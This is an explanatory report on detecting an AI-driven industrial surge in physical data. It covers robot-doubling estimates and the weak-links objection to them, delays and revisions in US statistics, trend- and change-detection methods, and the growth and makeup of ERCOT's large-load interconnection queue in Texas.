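# Physical signatures of an AI-driven industrial surge in energy, construction and trade data

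## What an AI-driven industrial surge would look like in physical terms

An industrial surge is growth in physical output far above historical rates, driven by AI that directs human labour or replaces it. Physical output means steel, machine tools, power plants, buildings, vehicles and robots, counted in tonnes, units or kilowatt-hours instead of dollars. This output currently doubles every few decades. In the extreme case, which researchers call an industrial explosion, automated factories would build more automated factories, and the doubling time might fall to about a year.

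An AI-driven industrial surge would need electricity, land, concrete, transformers, chips and machinery. Nearly all of these show up in existing records, since grid operators log requests for power, customs offices log imports, and statistical agencies survey builders. A measurable change in one of these quantities is a physical signature of the surge. There is no agreed growth rate at which a surge begins, but *AI and Explosive Growth Redux*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, defines "explosive" economic growth as more than 30% a year. In the simulations it describes, the economy exceeds that rate once AI has automated between 50% and 70% of economically useful tasks.

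People easily mistake two other developments for a surge because both are moving fast. One is progress in AI software, which can make a model far better at mathematics or programming without any new construction. The other is the compute build-out, the construction and equipping of data centers for AI, which is physical and large. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that US spending on AI computing, valued at rental prices, rose from about $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025. Yet US GDP growth stayed moderate, as they point out, and productivity figures barely moved. A country can build many data centers without changing its production of steel, cars and houses.

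### Three stages

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a research note from the group Forethought, gives the most detailed outline of how a surge might unfold. It divides the process into AI-directed human labour, fully autonomous robot factories, and nanotechnology. Davidson and Hadshar call the note rough and express limited confidence in its numbers.

Under AI-directed human labour, people still do the lifting and welding. Workers might wear phones with cameras so that an AI system can watch the job, advise each person as they work, and redesign the flow of a whole plant. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could make workers about twice as productive, since studies within firms suggest that the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times the average. They add a factor of about three for better-run organisations, roughly the gap between top firms and average ones, and a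 factor of two for office workers who move into manual jobs once AI does their old ones. Multiplying the three factors gives 12, which they round to about 10 times today's physical output.

That last factor has the least support. Manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide, so even moving every office worker into manual work would not double the manual workforce. The factor of three also depends on how much of a top firm's advantage comes from its management, which AI could copy quickly, and how much comes from its equipment, which would have to be built.

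The supply of human physical labour limits growth in this stage. In the next, robots and other machines would take over physical work, including making robots. A network of factories would collectively reproduce itself, with machines making parts for the machines that make parts, so no single robot would need to copy itself. A natural measure of growth is then the robot doubling time, the time it takes the stock of robots, or of automated machinery generally, to double. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that a doubling would take about a year with today's physical technology and abundant AI cognitive labour. In the appendix supporting that estimate, they give a looser figure of "a few years" and note that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each at some point doubled about every two years. They also expect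 growth to speed up, because robots get cheaper to make as factories gain experience. They estimate that the stock would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled.

Nanotechnology here means atomic-scale machines that can build a wide range of structures. The evidence for how fast they could multiply is mostly biological analogy. Small organisms reproduce faster than large ones, and fruit fly populations can double in days, so perhaps tiny machines could too. If they did, monthly statistics would be out of date by the time they were published.

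### A similar answer from industry tables

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, gets nearly the same doubling time for automated industry using a different method. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) assumes that AI can do human cognitive work at a competitive cost and can also operate robots, but assumes no other new technology. Binder calculates the doubling time from US government input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from every other, and from companion tables of the equipment and buildings each industry holds.

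A toy economy with a single product, machines, shows the logic. Each dollar of yearly output requires *k* dollars of machines already in place. Out of each dollar produced, a share *a* goes into materials and a share *d* replaces machines that wear out. Whatever is left can become new machines, so the fastest possible growth rate is

*g* = (1 − *a* − *d*) / *k*

and the doubling time is about 0.69 / *g*. With invented values of 0.4 for *a*, 0.1 for *d* and 0.9 for *k*, growth is 0.56 a year and output doubles in about 1.2 years. For a real economy the three numbers become large tables, and the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the highest rate at which all industries can expand together. Today's economy falls far short of that rate because extra factories would have no one to staff them. Americans therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the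 reinvested remainder replaces worn-out equipment. If industry can manufacture its workers, that reason disappears.

Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), gives the result under progressively less generous assumptions. The doubling times below follow from its growth rates.

| Assumption, added to those above it | Years to double, plants run as now | Years to double, plants run around the clock |
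|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots ($30,000 each) and chips replace labour | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mining, oil and gas need twice the capital | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Equipment takes 1 month to enter service, structures 6 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The last row matters most in practice, since nobody expects a society to reinvest everything. Binder's third instalment of *The AI Industrial Explosion* allows production methods to adapt to machine labour, which shortens the doubling time to between four and eight months, before accounting for consumption.

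The mix of industries may be a more useful sign of an industrial surge than the overall growth rate. In the fastest-growing version of Binder's modeled economy, machinery's share of output is 16 times its present level, primary metals' share is 11 times and construction's is about four times. Data centers account for half a percent of output. An industrial surge would therefore look quite different from the compute build-out, with the largest changes in machine shops and smelters.

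An economy cannot switch to that mix immediately. The second part of Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that, from today's mix, machinery and metals output could double within months because both start small. Electricity is already a large industry and needs a lot of capital to expand, so its first doubling takes about four years and the next about two. These estimates assume an ideal planner who allocates capital perfectly, so real investors would be slower.

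### The objection from weak links

Many economists think such estimates miss how production works. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) treat output as the joint product of many complementary tasks, so the slowest task holds back the rest. Even if 95% of the tasks had unlimited output, the total would still be limited. They measured automation's contribution to US growth over the past 70 years, built a model on that history and ran it forward. In the model, growth accelerates slowly. Output is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and only 19% higher by 2060. Jones and Tonetti call their numbers very preliminary, and they used ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks each sector had automated.

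Binder accepts that some tasks may be hard to automate but argues that output could still grow a great deal. If humans must still do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 can all move to it. That task then has 20 times as many workers, so output can grow 20-fold before labour runs short again. Binder expects AI to have learned the remaining task by then.

The reply works if the freed workers can do the job that remains. It is weaker where the bottleneck is a rare skill or machine. In a discussion of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader suggested that the most advanced chip factories, which have long lead times, could be such a bottleneck. Binder doubted this because chips make up a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, but had not studied the question in detail.

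Much of the remaining disagreement is about timing. Binder counts from the day machines can do practically everything. Jones and Tonetti ask how long it takes to get there if automation speeds up only as fast as its history suggests. In their model, growth accelerates for at least 75 years and rises to 5% a year or more in every scenario. Yet over those 75 years, output per person is much the same whether the path ends in explosive growth or people keep a few tasks permanently. Whether AI will make automation speed up faster than its history suggests depends on the technology, and neither calculation can settle it, which is one reason to watch the physical data.

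### One project, from decision to output

A surge would appear in energy, construction and trade data as many separate projects. Whether a company is building a data center or a robot factory, it follows roughly the same steps, and each step leaves its own kind of record.

| Step | Records that outsiders can read |
|---|---|
| Land purchase and grid request | Deeds and zoning files; the interconnection queue, a grid's list of projects asking to connect |
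| Equipment orders | Manufacturers' reported orders and backlogs (orders accepted but not yet delivered) |
| Construction | Building permits, satellite images, the US Census Bureau's monthly figure for construction work done |
| Delivery of chips or machines | Customs entries for goods that cross a border; suppliers' sales |
| Power draw | Grid demand and electricity sales |
| Production | Output and shipment statistics for a factory; mostly company revenue for a data center |

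The steps overlap, and the first can come years before the last. Putting up the shell of a US data center takes 18 to 24 months, according to Electrical Contractor's *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center*, but the wait between requesting power and getting it now averages four years, up from 12 to 18 months in 2022. During that time the utility studies the load, plans upgrades, buys equipment and builds lines and substations. A grid request made today may therefore help predict electricity demand in 2030.

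The biggest AI sites usually start operating sooner than average. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years from the start of construction to operation. Some developers shorten the wait by generating electricity on site. This behind-the-meter power may never appear in grid demand figures, so grid data can miss the fastest projects.

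Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical capital cost of a data centre at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Computing hardware accounts for $30 billion of that, and the remaining $14 billion covers the building, cooling and electrical equipment, construction labour and land. Construction spending data alone would therefore miss at least two-thirds of the investment, most of which passes through the chip and server trade. Project dates are also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates timelines from satellite images, permits and company statements, which arrive at irregular intervals, and dates each milestone to the earliest point at which the site is likely to have reached it.

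A robot factory follows the same path, but in different proportions. It needs machine tools instead of chips, and statisticians can count the robots it produces. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that building a factory takes six to nine months in China under strong demand and two years or more in most Western countries.

### Stocks and flows, gigawatts and terawatt-hours

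Some records in the table describe a stock, the amount of something that exists at a given moment, and others describe a flow, the amount added or used up over a period. The number of robots in operation is a stock, and the number built per year is a flow. Electricity is also measured in two ways. Power, in gigawatts, is the rate at which a site draws electricity at a given moment, and energy, in terawatt-hours, is the total it uses over a period.

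If each robot draws about one kilowatt, as Binder assumes, one million robots draw one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear plant. Running around the clock, they use 8.76 terawatt-hours a year. If factories add 500,000 robots a year to this stock and none break down, it doubles to two million in two years. At that rate, the next doubling takes four years and the one after that eight. The doubling time stays constant only if yearly additions rise. A record stock of robots, or a record year of data-center construction, is therefore weak evidence of self-feeding growth unless yearly additions are also rising.

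The same gigawatt could run about 83,000 AI servers, using Binder's figure of 12 kilowatts each, and a grid operator's chart would look the same whether the power went to robots or servers.

### Why software leaves so little trace at first

Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to automate thinking before physical work, and to improve faster at thinking. By their estimates, AI algorithms double in efficiency in a year or less, while robot technology takes one to four years. A company that has trained a capable model can run millions of copies on chips it already owns, but even with a perfect humanoid robot design, building the first few million robots would take years.

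Korinek and McKelvey estimate that US computing capacity for AI roughly tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, while the output of AI systems, adjusted for quality, grew more than 20-fold each year. The 20-fold figure deserves some caution because the adjustment relies on benchmark scores, whose link to economic value is uncertain. Still, *Where is AI in GDP statistics*, a related policy brief by Korinek and McKelvey, identifies better algorithms, which require no construction, as the largest source of that growth, ahead of new data centers and more efficient chips.

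Cheap software by itself also does little to raise the output of physical goods. Software spending is about 2% of the US economy (Conversable Economist, *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least*, 2026), so the gain to total output would be limited even if all software were free.

The early signs of AI changing physical production may be odd. AI-directed workers would at first get more out of existing plants, so shipments and material use could rise with no jump in construction. Once investors started building automated factories in earnest, Binder expects they would outbid everyone else for machinery and building crews. Prices of physical goods would rise, idle factories would reopen, and factory employment might well grow while the boom lasted. Orders for machine tools and metals would climb early, while electricity generation, which many people would check first, would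 be among the last series to double.

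## Why statistics arrive late and how noise hides a change

If orders for machine tools began to climb in March, outsiders would not learn of it that month and might not be sure of it until the following year. The delay has four parts. The first is lead time, which runs from a company's decision to the first activity that someone records. The reporting period, usually a month or a quarter, then has to end. After that comes the publication lag, the time a statistical agency takes to collect, check and release the figure. Finally, one reading is rarely enough to distinguish a real change from ordinary variation, so observers must wait for more.

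For a lead time *L*, a reporting period *P*, a publication lag *G* and *n* readings, the total is

delay = *L* + *nP* + *G*

Suppose a company breaks ground on a factory 12 months after deciding to build it. The U.S. Census Bureau publishes US construction figures monthly, with a lag of about a month. Its *Construction Spending* calendar lists the October 2026 figure for 1 December. According to the Bureau's *Monthly Construction Spending, December 2025* (2026), a trend may take two months to establish for total construction and up to eight for a single category. If it takes eight, the change becomes clear 12 + 8 + 1 = 21 months after the decision.

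Faster publication could shorten the delay by a few weeks at most, while using an earlier record, such as a grid request, could shorten it by a year or more. Planning records can also help. In BuiltWorlds' *The Construction Industry at a Glance*, a forecaster at the data firm Dodge Construction Network expected strong planning in September 2025 to be followed by stronger construction spending in early 2027. But early records describe intentions, which developers can abandon cheaply.

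### From the end of the month to the release

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Recovery Plan for Census' Principal Federal Economic Indicators* describes how staff produce a monthly figure. They start collecting data only after the month ends, so that responses cover the whole month, and collection might take ten business days. Analysts then look for outliers, estimate values for firms that did not reply, adjust for seasonal patterns and send the result for approval. The estimates for missing firms generally draw on the previous month's data, so the first figures might be too low if activity suddenly accelerated.

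The normal lags below come from the original dates in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Release Schedule Updates* (2025) and from *The Reliability of BEA Statistics* (2026), an article by the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP.

| US statistic | Reporting period | Normal lag |
|---|---|---|
| Construction spending | Month | About a month |
| Manufacturers' shipments, inventories and orders | Month | About a month |
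| Trade in goods and services | Month | About five weeks |
| GDP, first estimate | Quarter | 30 days |
| Exports and imports in the full international accounts | Quarter | 80 days |
| GDP by state | Quarter | 90 days |

A long reporting period also dilutes a recent change. If output jumps in the last month of a quarter, the percentage rise in the quarterly total is only about a third as large.

### When publication stops

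A government shutdown makes these lags longer. US government funding lapsed on 1 October 2025, and the Census Bureau stopped work on its indicators until 12 November. It had already collected the August construction data, but it released them on 17 November instead of 1 October. Field staff could not collect September construction data during the shutdown, and the bureau collected no October data for any of its main indicators. This also delayed November's data, because the bureau needs a complete previous month to process the next one.

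The October construction figures came out on 21 January 2026, 82 days after the month ended, and KPMG's *Construction spending rebounded in October* (2026) covered them the same day. A surge that began in October would not have appeared in the official construction data until then. BEA (2025) cancelled its usual first estimate of third-quarter GDP and published an initial figure on 23 December, 84 days after the quarter ended.

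The government cancelled its October employment and consumer price reports because it could not collect the data retroactively, according to Reuters' *US Census Bureau says implementing strategies to bring economic data releases* (2025). BEA (2026) used the average of September and November where October prices were missing. This is a sensible repair, but it hides anything unusual that happened to prices in October.

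Private data can fill part of such a gap. GlobeSt (2025) reported that Dodge published its own construction estimates using nearly the same method as the Census Bureau. But the bureau uses some of Dodge's data, so the two sources are not fully independent.

The statistics took months to get back on schedule. In the recovery plan's example, an indicator that starts 40 days behind catches up after four reporting periods if staff cut its processing time from 30 days to 20. Construction figures took longer. December's appeared on 27 February 2026, and the bureau moved the release of January's from 2 March to 23 March.

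### Where noise comes from

Even statistics that arrive on time contain movement unrelated to the change an observer is looking for. Some of it is sampling error, because agencies survey only some projects and firms. The Census Bureau estimated that total construction spending rose 0.3% in December 2025, plus or minus 0.5 percentage points, so spending may have fallen.

Seasonal adjustment is another source of noise. Unadjusted monthly construction spending fell from $202 billion in August 2025 to $163 billion in December, a drop of 19%, mostly because builders do less in winter. The seasonally adjusted annual rate fell by only 0.4%, because the adjustment cut August by about 10% and raised December by about 11%. An error of one percentage point in the December adjustment would move the annual rate by about $20 billion, while the reported rise from November was under $6 billion. A surge could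 also change the seasonal pattern. If companies rushed to build factories and power plants through the winter, adjustments based on ordinary years would overstate the winter figures.

Many construction and trade series are measured in dollars, so they rise with prices even when physical quantities do not. KPMG noted that construction spending fell 1% in the year to October 2025, while construction costs other than labour rose 2.7%. If labour costs rose at the same rate, the physical volume of building fell by about 3.6%. Binder expects investors in a surge to bid up the price of machinery and building crews, which would probably widen the gap between spending and physical volume.

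Large projects make construction data rise and fall sharply. A hypothetical $20 billion factory built evenly over three years would add about $6.7 billion a year, or 3% of US manufacturing construction at its December 2025 rate. That 3% would disappear when the factory was finished. Something similar has been happening on a larger scale. Construction Dive reported that factory construction had fallen nearly 10% in a year. The economist Anirban Basu attributed the decline to trade policy and the winding down of huge projects supported by the CHIPS Act, a US subsidy law for chip factories. The decline alone therefore doesn't show whether AI is increasing industrial activity.

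### Figures that change after publication

Agencies also revise published figures as fuller data arrive. Each dated version of a series is called a vintage, and two vintages can show opposite changes for the same period. Batten's *U.S. Construction Spending Slipped in September but Rebounded in October* reported the first figures for those months as $2,164.3 billion and $2,175.2 billion at annual rates, a rise of 0.5%. By 27 February, five weeks later, the Census Bureau had revised them to $2,169.5 billion and $2,167.9 billion. The revision turned the October rebound, which was also KPMG's headline, into a slight fall.

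Revisions can continue for decades. Croushore (2008), in *Frontiers of Real-Time Data Analysis*, tracked estimates of US consumer spending growth for one quarter of 1973. The government first put it at 0.8%. By 1982 the figure was −1.3%, and by 2003 it was −0.2%. Averaging over longer periods does not fully solve the problem. Annual growth in consumer spending from 1990 to 1994 averaged 2.1% in the data available in 1999 and 2.6% in the data available in 2007.

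BEA revises its estimates of investment more than its estimates of GDP. Fixler, de Francisco and Schaaf (2024) compared BEA's early and late estimates for 1999 to 2022 in *Revisions to Gross Domestic Product, Gross Domestic Income, and Their Major Components*. The table gives the average absolute revision to the first estimate, in percentage points of annualized nominal growth.

| Component | After 3 months | At the first annual update | In the latest vintage |
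|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Business structures | 4.7 | 7.6 | 9.0 |
| Equipment and intellectual property | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Imports | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.5 |

A surge should appear in spending on business structures, which include factories, offices and power plants. Annualizing multiplies a quarter's growth by about four, so a nine-point revision to the annualized rate amounts to roughly 2% of the quarter's spending. That revision is small compared with a jump from 20% to 100% annual growth. A doubling of GDP growth from 2% to 4% is harder to detect, because the average revision to GDP growth is more than half as large as the change.

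First estimates for structures were also too low, by an average of 3.8 points. Fixler and colleagues treat this as statistically indistinguishable from zero, but they appear to judge it against the 11-point spread of individual revisions. The standard error of an average over 96 quarters would be closer to one point, so the underestimate is probably real.

Early figures have become more reliable. The average revision to GDP growth between the 30-day and 90-day estimates was 0.52 percentage points from 2000 to 2024, and BEA says it has more than halved since 2010–2014. One reason is that BEA began receiving trade data sooner. The average revision to import growth between the first and second estimates fell from 1.58 percentage points in 2010–2014 to 0.64 in 2015–2019.

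The reliability of a surprising first figure depends on how the agency produces it. Some agencies publish a figure close to the best available forecast of the final number, so nobody can predict the revision. Others publish the sample result without removing its error, so an unusually high first figure will probably be revised down. Croushore cites research that puts US GDP in the first group and most components of British GDP in the second. Forecasts tend to be smoother than the outcome, and BEA fills gaps in its early data with trend projections. Both could make the start of a surge look milder than it was. One study in Croushore's review found that GDP was misleading at turning points.

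Agencies also revise old figures. Engineering Inc.'s *New Data Signals Shift from Manufacturing to Digital Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the Census Bureau revised seasonally adjusted construction data back to January 2019 with its May 2026 release. In its 2026 annual update, BEA (2026) revised national figures back to early 2021. Anyone testing whether a warning sign would have worked in the past therefore needs the figures as they were published at the time.

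### How many months it takes to be sure

The wait depends on the size of the change and the amount of noise. Taking the logarithm of a monthly series turns steady percentage growth into a straight line whose slope is the monthly growth rate. Noise scatters the readings around that line with a standard deviation σ. If the noise in each month is independent of the others, the slope of the best-fitting line through *n* readings has a standard error of

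σ √(12 / (*n*(*n*² − 1)))

Now let monthly growth rise by δ above a known baseline. The rise stands out at *z* standard errors when

*n*(*n*² − 1) ≥ 12*z*²σ² / δ²

The standard error comes from ordinary regression theory. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998) used it in *Factors affecting the detection of trends* to work out how many years of measurements it takes to detect changes in ozone and ultraviolet light.

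If annual growth rises from 20% to 100%, monthly log growth rises by δ = (ln 2 − ln 1.2)/12, or about 0.043. With σ at 3% and *z* at 3, the right-hand side is about 54. The left-hand side is 24 with three monthly readings and 60 with four, so four months are enough. All the inputs below are illustrative.

| Rise in annual growth | Noise (σ) | Months to reach 3 standard errors | Months for a 90% chance of detection |
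|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 100% | 3% | 4 | 5 |
| 20% to 100% | 10% | 9 | 11 |
| 2% to 4% | 2% | 26 | 33 |

The last column accounts for uncertainty in the estimated slope. If the true change equals three standard errors, the estimate will fall below three about half the time. Weatherhead and colleagues test at two standard errors and use 3.3 in their formula to get a 90% chance of detection. Adding the same margin of 1.3 to three gives 4.3.

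The left-hand side grows roughly with the cube of *n*, so extra months of data make a change much easier to detect. Halving the noise shortens the wait by only about 37%.

Economic noise is seldom independent from month to month. A cold winter or a strike can depress several readings in a row, and the run looks like a trend. If φ is the correlation between one month's noise and the next, the wait to detect a real trend grows by a factor of about [(1 + φ)/(1 − φ)]^(1/3). At φ = 0.5 the factor is 1.44, so nine months becomes about 13 and 26 months becomes about 37. Weatherhead and colleagues also found that a sudden shift in the level of a series, such as one caused by a change of instrument, can add 50% or more to the wait. A new survey definition or a reclassified customs code could do the same to economic data.

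### False alarms against delay

The formula is also optimistic in assuming that observers know which month the change began. In practice they check again with every release, and each check is another chance to mistake noise for a change. A normally distributed reading will land more than three standard errors above its average by chance about once in 740 checks. Someone watching 60 monthly series makes 720 checks a year and should expect about one false alarm in that time, if the checks are independent.

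A common tool for this problem is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954. It keeps a running total of how far readings exceed normal, so several mildly high months can count as much as one extreme month. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, gives the recipe. Express each reading *y* as a number of standard deviations above its usual average, subtract an allowance *k*, add the result to the previous total and reset the total to zero if it turns negative:

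*C*(new) = max(0, *C*(old) + *y* − *k*)

The usual choice for *k* is half the shift one wants to catch. An alarm sounds when the total passes a threshold *h*. Suppose *k* is 0.5, *h* is 4 and the monthly readings are 0.2, −0.6, 1.4, 0.9, 1.8, 1.1 and 1.9. The totals are then 0, 0, 0.9, 1.3, 2.6, 3.2 and 4.6, so the alarm sounds in the seventh month, although no single reading reached two standard deviations.

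A test with a lower threshold detects a change sooner but gives more false alarms. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, describes the aim as the shortest average delay for a tolerable rate of false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the trade-off with a simulated series whose average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 readings. The test detected the rise 60 readings later with a threshold of 2, which would be five years of monthly data, but gave a false alarm at reading 112 when the threshold was 1.

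Xie and colleagues also give a formula for how much reducing false alarms delays detection. When false alarms are rare, the average delay grows with the logarithm of the time between them. Making them ten times rarer adds about 4.6 readings to the delay for a shift of one standard deviation, and about 460 readings, or 38 years of monthly data, for a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation. An observer looking only for very large changes can therefore set a strict threshold and detect them only a few months later.

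## Requests to connect to the electricity grid

A request for grid power is one of the earliest traces of a planned data center or large factory. Grid operators keep one queue of interconnection requests for large loads, which are customers big enough to need their own grid study, and another for power plants and batteries that would supply electricity.

*System Planning and Weatherization Update* (Hobbs, 2025) reported that the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), the state's main grid operator, was tracking 63 GW of requests to connect large loads in December 2024 and 226 GW in November 2025. *Interconnection and Grid Analysis Update* (Billo, 2026) gave 438 GW for the start of June 2026. By August the total was about 474 GW, according to a letter from Governor Greg Abbott that Utility Dive (2026) described. That is five and a half times the peak-demand record of 85.5 GW set in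 August 2023 (ERCOT, 2026), and more than five times the new record set in July 2026. Large loads already running drew only about 4.4 GW that month.

### How the two queues work

The steps below combine the stages in Billo's presentations to ERCOT's board with the entry requirements of the utility AEP Texas. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* lists those requirements.

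| Step | Large load (75 MW or more) | Power plant or battery |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Customer applies to the local utility, which passes the request to ERCOT | Developer applies, and a screening study follows |
| Commitment | Study fee, control of a site, proof of funds, construction money up front | Control of a site |
| Study | Effect of the new demand on the grid | Effect of the new supply on the grid |
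| Agreement | Contract to connect | Contract to connect |
| Stability check | 5 to 8 months before the site first takes power | 5 to 8 months before the plant first runs with the grid |
| Energization | ERCOT approves the connection, and demand builds up | ERCOT approves the connection, then commercial operation |

The last step, reaching peak demand, can take a data center years. In August 2026, 17 large loads had passed the stability check and planned to start that year. Utility Dive reported that they would take about five years to reach their combined peak demand of about 6.6 GW.

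ERCOT publishes totals for both queues in a monthly overview. The June 2026 edition came out on 17 July and the July edition on 17 August, so the lag is about two and a half weeks, which is shorter than the lag for US construction spending. For power plants, ERCOT also publishes a monthly status report with breakdowns by fuel and by zone.

Outsiders learn much less about loads than about generation. ERCOT's rules allow it to publish the load queue only as total megawatts, according to *439 gigawatts are waiting. 3.9 are live* by lli-radar, an independent tracker that extracts the totals from ERCOT's slides. The tracker found 30 sets of slides for the 44 months from September 2022 to May 2026, so the record has gaps. Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* points out that load requests lack the standard transparency rules that cover generation. One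 reason is commercial secrecy, since a request can reveal where a company plans to expand. ERCOT merges any category with fewer than five customers to protect their data. It is building an online portal for large loads, but lli-radar expects only customers to have access.

### What stands behind the Texas total

Most of the requests are at a very early stage. ERCOT (2026) gave this breakdown in its report for April.

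| Stage | GW | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321 | 72% |
| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 | 21% |
| Study requirements met | 22 | 5% |
| Approved to energize, not yet operating | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| Observed operating | 5.9 | 1.3% |

The rows add up to ERCOT's published total of 445.8 GW, so the "queue" includes sites that are already running. It would keep growing even if every project went ahead on schedule.

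The 5.9 GW in the last row and the tracker's 3.9 GW operating in March are both ERCOT figures, but ERCOT calculates them differently. It gets the larger figure by adding up the highest demand it has ever recorded at each site, and the smaller by adding up each site's highest demand in a single month. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) confirms the tracker's March figures of 9,042 MW approved and 3,883 MW operating, although its slide misprints the year as 2025. ERCOT dated the update 13 March, so its operating figure covers less than half the month.

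ERCOT switched from the all-time measure to the monthly one in its regular updates, which makes growth hard to track. The 2023 and 2024 figures below come from ERCOT's *LLI Queue Status Update* (2023, 2024). The later figures come from the March update and ERCOT's monthly overviews: ERCOT (2025), ERCOT (2026) for June, and ERCOT (2026) for July.

| Date | Approved to energize (GW) | Operating (GW) | Peak used for each site |
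|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 3.2 | 2.4 | All-time |
| September 2024 | 5.5 | 3.3 | All-time |
| Autumn 2025 | 7.5 | 4.1 | One month |
| March 2026 | 9.0 | 3.9 | One month |
| June 2026 | 8.9 | 4.0 | One month |
| July 2026 | 9.5 | 4.4 | One month |

On the all-time measure, operating load rose from 3.3 GW in September 2024 to 5.9 GW in April 2026, or about 45% a year. This measure overstates growth because it cannot fall when a site cuts its use. On the monthly measure, which varies with how heavily each site is running, load rose only 6% between autumn 2025 and July 2026. Approved capacity grew by about a third a year from September 2024 to July 2026, which is fast but far slower than the growth in requests.

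### Why 0.9% is not the completion rate

The tracker's figure of 0.9% is the 3.9 GW operating in March 2026 divided by a queue of about 410 GW. At least 347 of those 410 GW joined the queue after December 2024, and the wait for power now averages four years, according to Electrical Contractor. Almost none of these newer projects could have been running by March, however sound they were, so the figure does not show that 99% of projects fail.

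A simple formula shows how strong this effect is. Suppose the total of all requests ever made doubles every *D* years, each successful project takes *T* years, and a share *p* of the requested capacity is eventually built. The capacity operating today comes from requests made at least *T* years ago, so

operating load / total requests = *p* × 2^(−*T*/*D*)

If requests double every year and projects take four years to complete, the ratio of operating capacity to total requested capacity is *p*/16, where *p* is the share of requested capacity that gets built. Even if developers complete half of what they request, only about 3% of the total will be operating at any time. The Texas queue grew from 38.1 GW in September 2022 to 439 GW in May 2026, doubling about once a year. At that growth rate, and with four-year projects, a ratio of 0.9% would imply that about 14% of requested capacity gets built.

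That estimate is rough, since most of the growth came in the last 18 months and cancelled projects are removed from the total. Comparing today's operating load with the September 2022 queue gives a similar figure of 10% to 15%, depending on how operating load is measured. However, some of the sites now running may have applied after that date, and some of the 2022 applicants may still connect.

A better method is to follow all the requests filed in a single year and record annually how much of their capacity is operating, withdrawn or still waiting. In an invented example, developers request 20 GW in 2023. Three years later, 3 GW is operating, developers have withdrawn 12 GW and 5 GW is still waiting. The completion rate so far is 15%, and it can't end up higher than 40%. An analyst can then compare the 2024 requests with the 2023 requests at the same age, which removes the distortion from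 a rush of new requests. Tracking the number of projects as well as their capacity helps, because a few very large sites can dominate the capacity figures.

ERCOT reported receiving 152 large-load requests from 2022 to 2024 and 225 in 2025 up to mid-November. Billo reported another 198 in the first quarter of 2026. Outsiders would need a list of projects to match these requests to their outcomes, but ERCOT can make that match itself. In May 2026 it proposed to regulators that it scale down its demand forecast by a historical "realization rate", the share of expected computing loads that had actually started up, according to ERCOT (2026). It later recommended a different method, which counts only projects that qualify for its new study process.

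### Duplicate and speculative requests

Developers can request power at several sites for one planned data center and build wherever they can connect first. If a developer files four requests for a single 1 GW campus, the queue grows by 4 GW, but at most 1 GW of that increase will ever operate. If developers generally moved from two requests per campus to four, the queue would double even if they planned no additional capacity. Outsiders cannot remove the duplicates because they do not know who filed which request. AEP Texas tries to identify duplicates by requiring applicants to disclose overlapping projects.

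Other requests are speculative. A developer may have land and a target capacity but no financing, engineering plan or tenant. Such requests still show that someone expects demand for computing, but their number may depend more on the application fee than on plans to build. Long waits probably encourage speculative requests, since a developer who expects to wait four years has good reason to apply early and in several places. A queue can therefore grow because the grid connects projects more slowly than before.

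Some stalled projects also stay in the queue. ERCOT's *LLI Queue Status Update* (2023) noted that some projects had not moved for several months, and that ERCOT would ask utilities whether those projects still belonged there.

These requests have distorted official forecasts. ERCOT's preliminary forecast in April 2026, built from utilities' data under new state requirements, put Texas demand at 368 GW in 2032, more than four times the 2023 record. ERCOT itself considers such forecasts wrong because so many data centers apply prematurely, according to *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy* (Cobler, 2026). The same forecast put peak demand at 278 GW in 2029, while the consultancy Ascend Analytics expected 120 GW in 2030 (Utility Dive, 2026), a difference larger than current Texas demand.

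### How rule changes move the series

A new deadline can produce a burst of requests. ERCOT was preparing to replace its one-by-one studies with a joint study, and the old process was due to end on 10 July 2026. Billo linked the 198 requests of early 2026 to that change. A delay in adding applications to the queue made the jump look even sharper. On 13 March, ERCOT had 137 new submissions, totalling about 140 GW, that it had not yet added. When it added them later that month, the tracker's series rose by 172 GW in one step. The queue appeared to grow by nearly three-quarters in a few weeks, although the applications had arrived earlier.

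Deposits and stricter entry rules make it expensive to hold a place in the queue, so weak projects leave. The queue can then shrink even while construction speeds up, so a fall in the total after a rule change is poor evidence of a slowdown. The rule change shifts the level of the series, which makes any real trend slower to detect.

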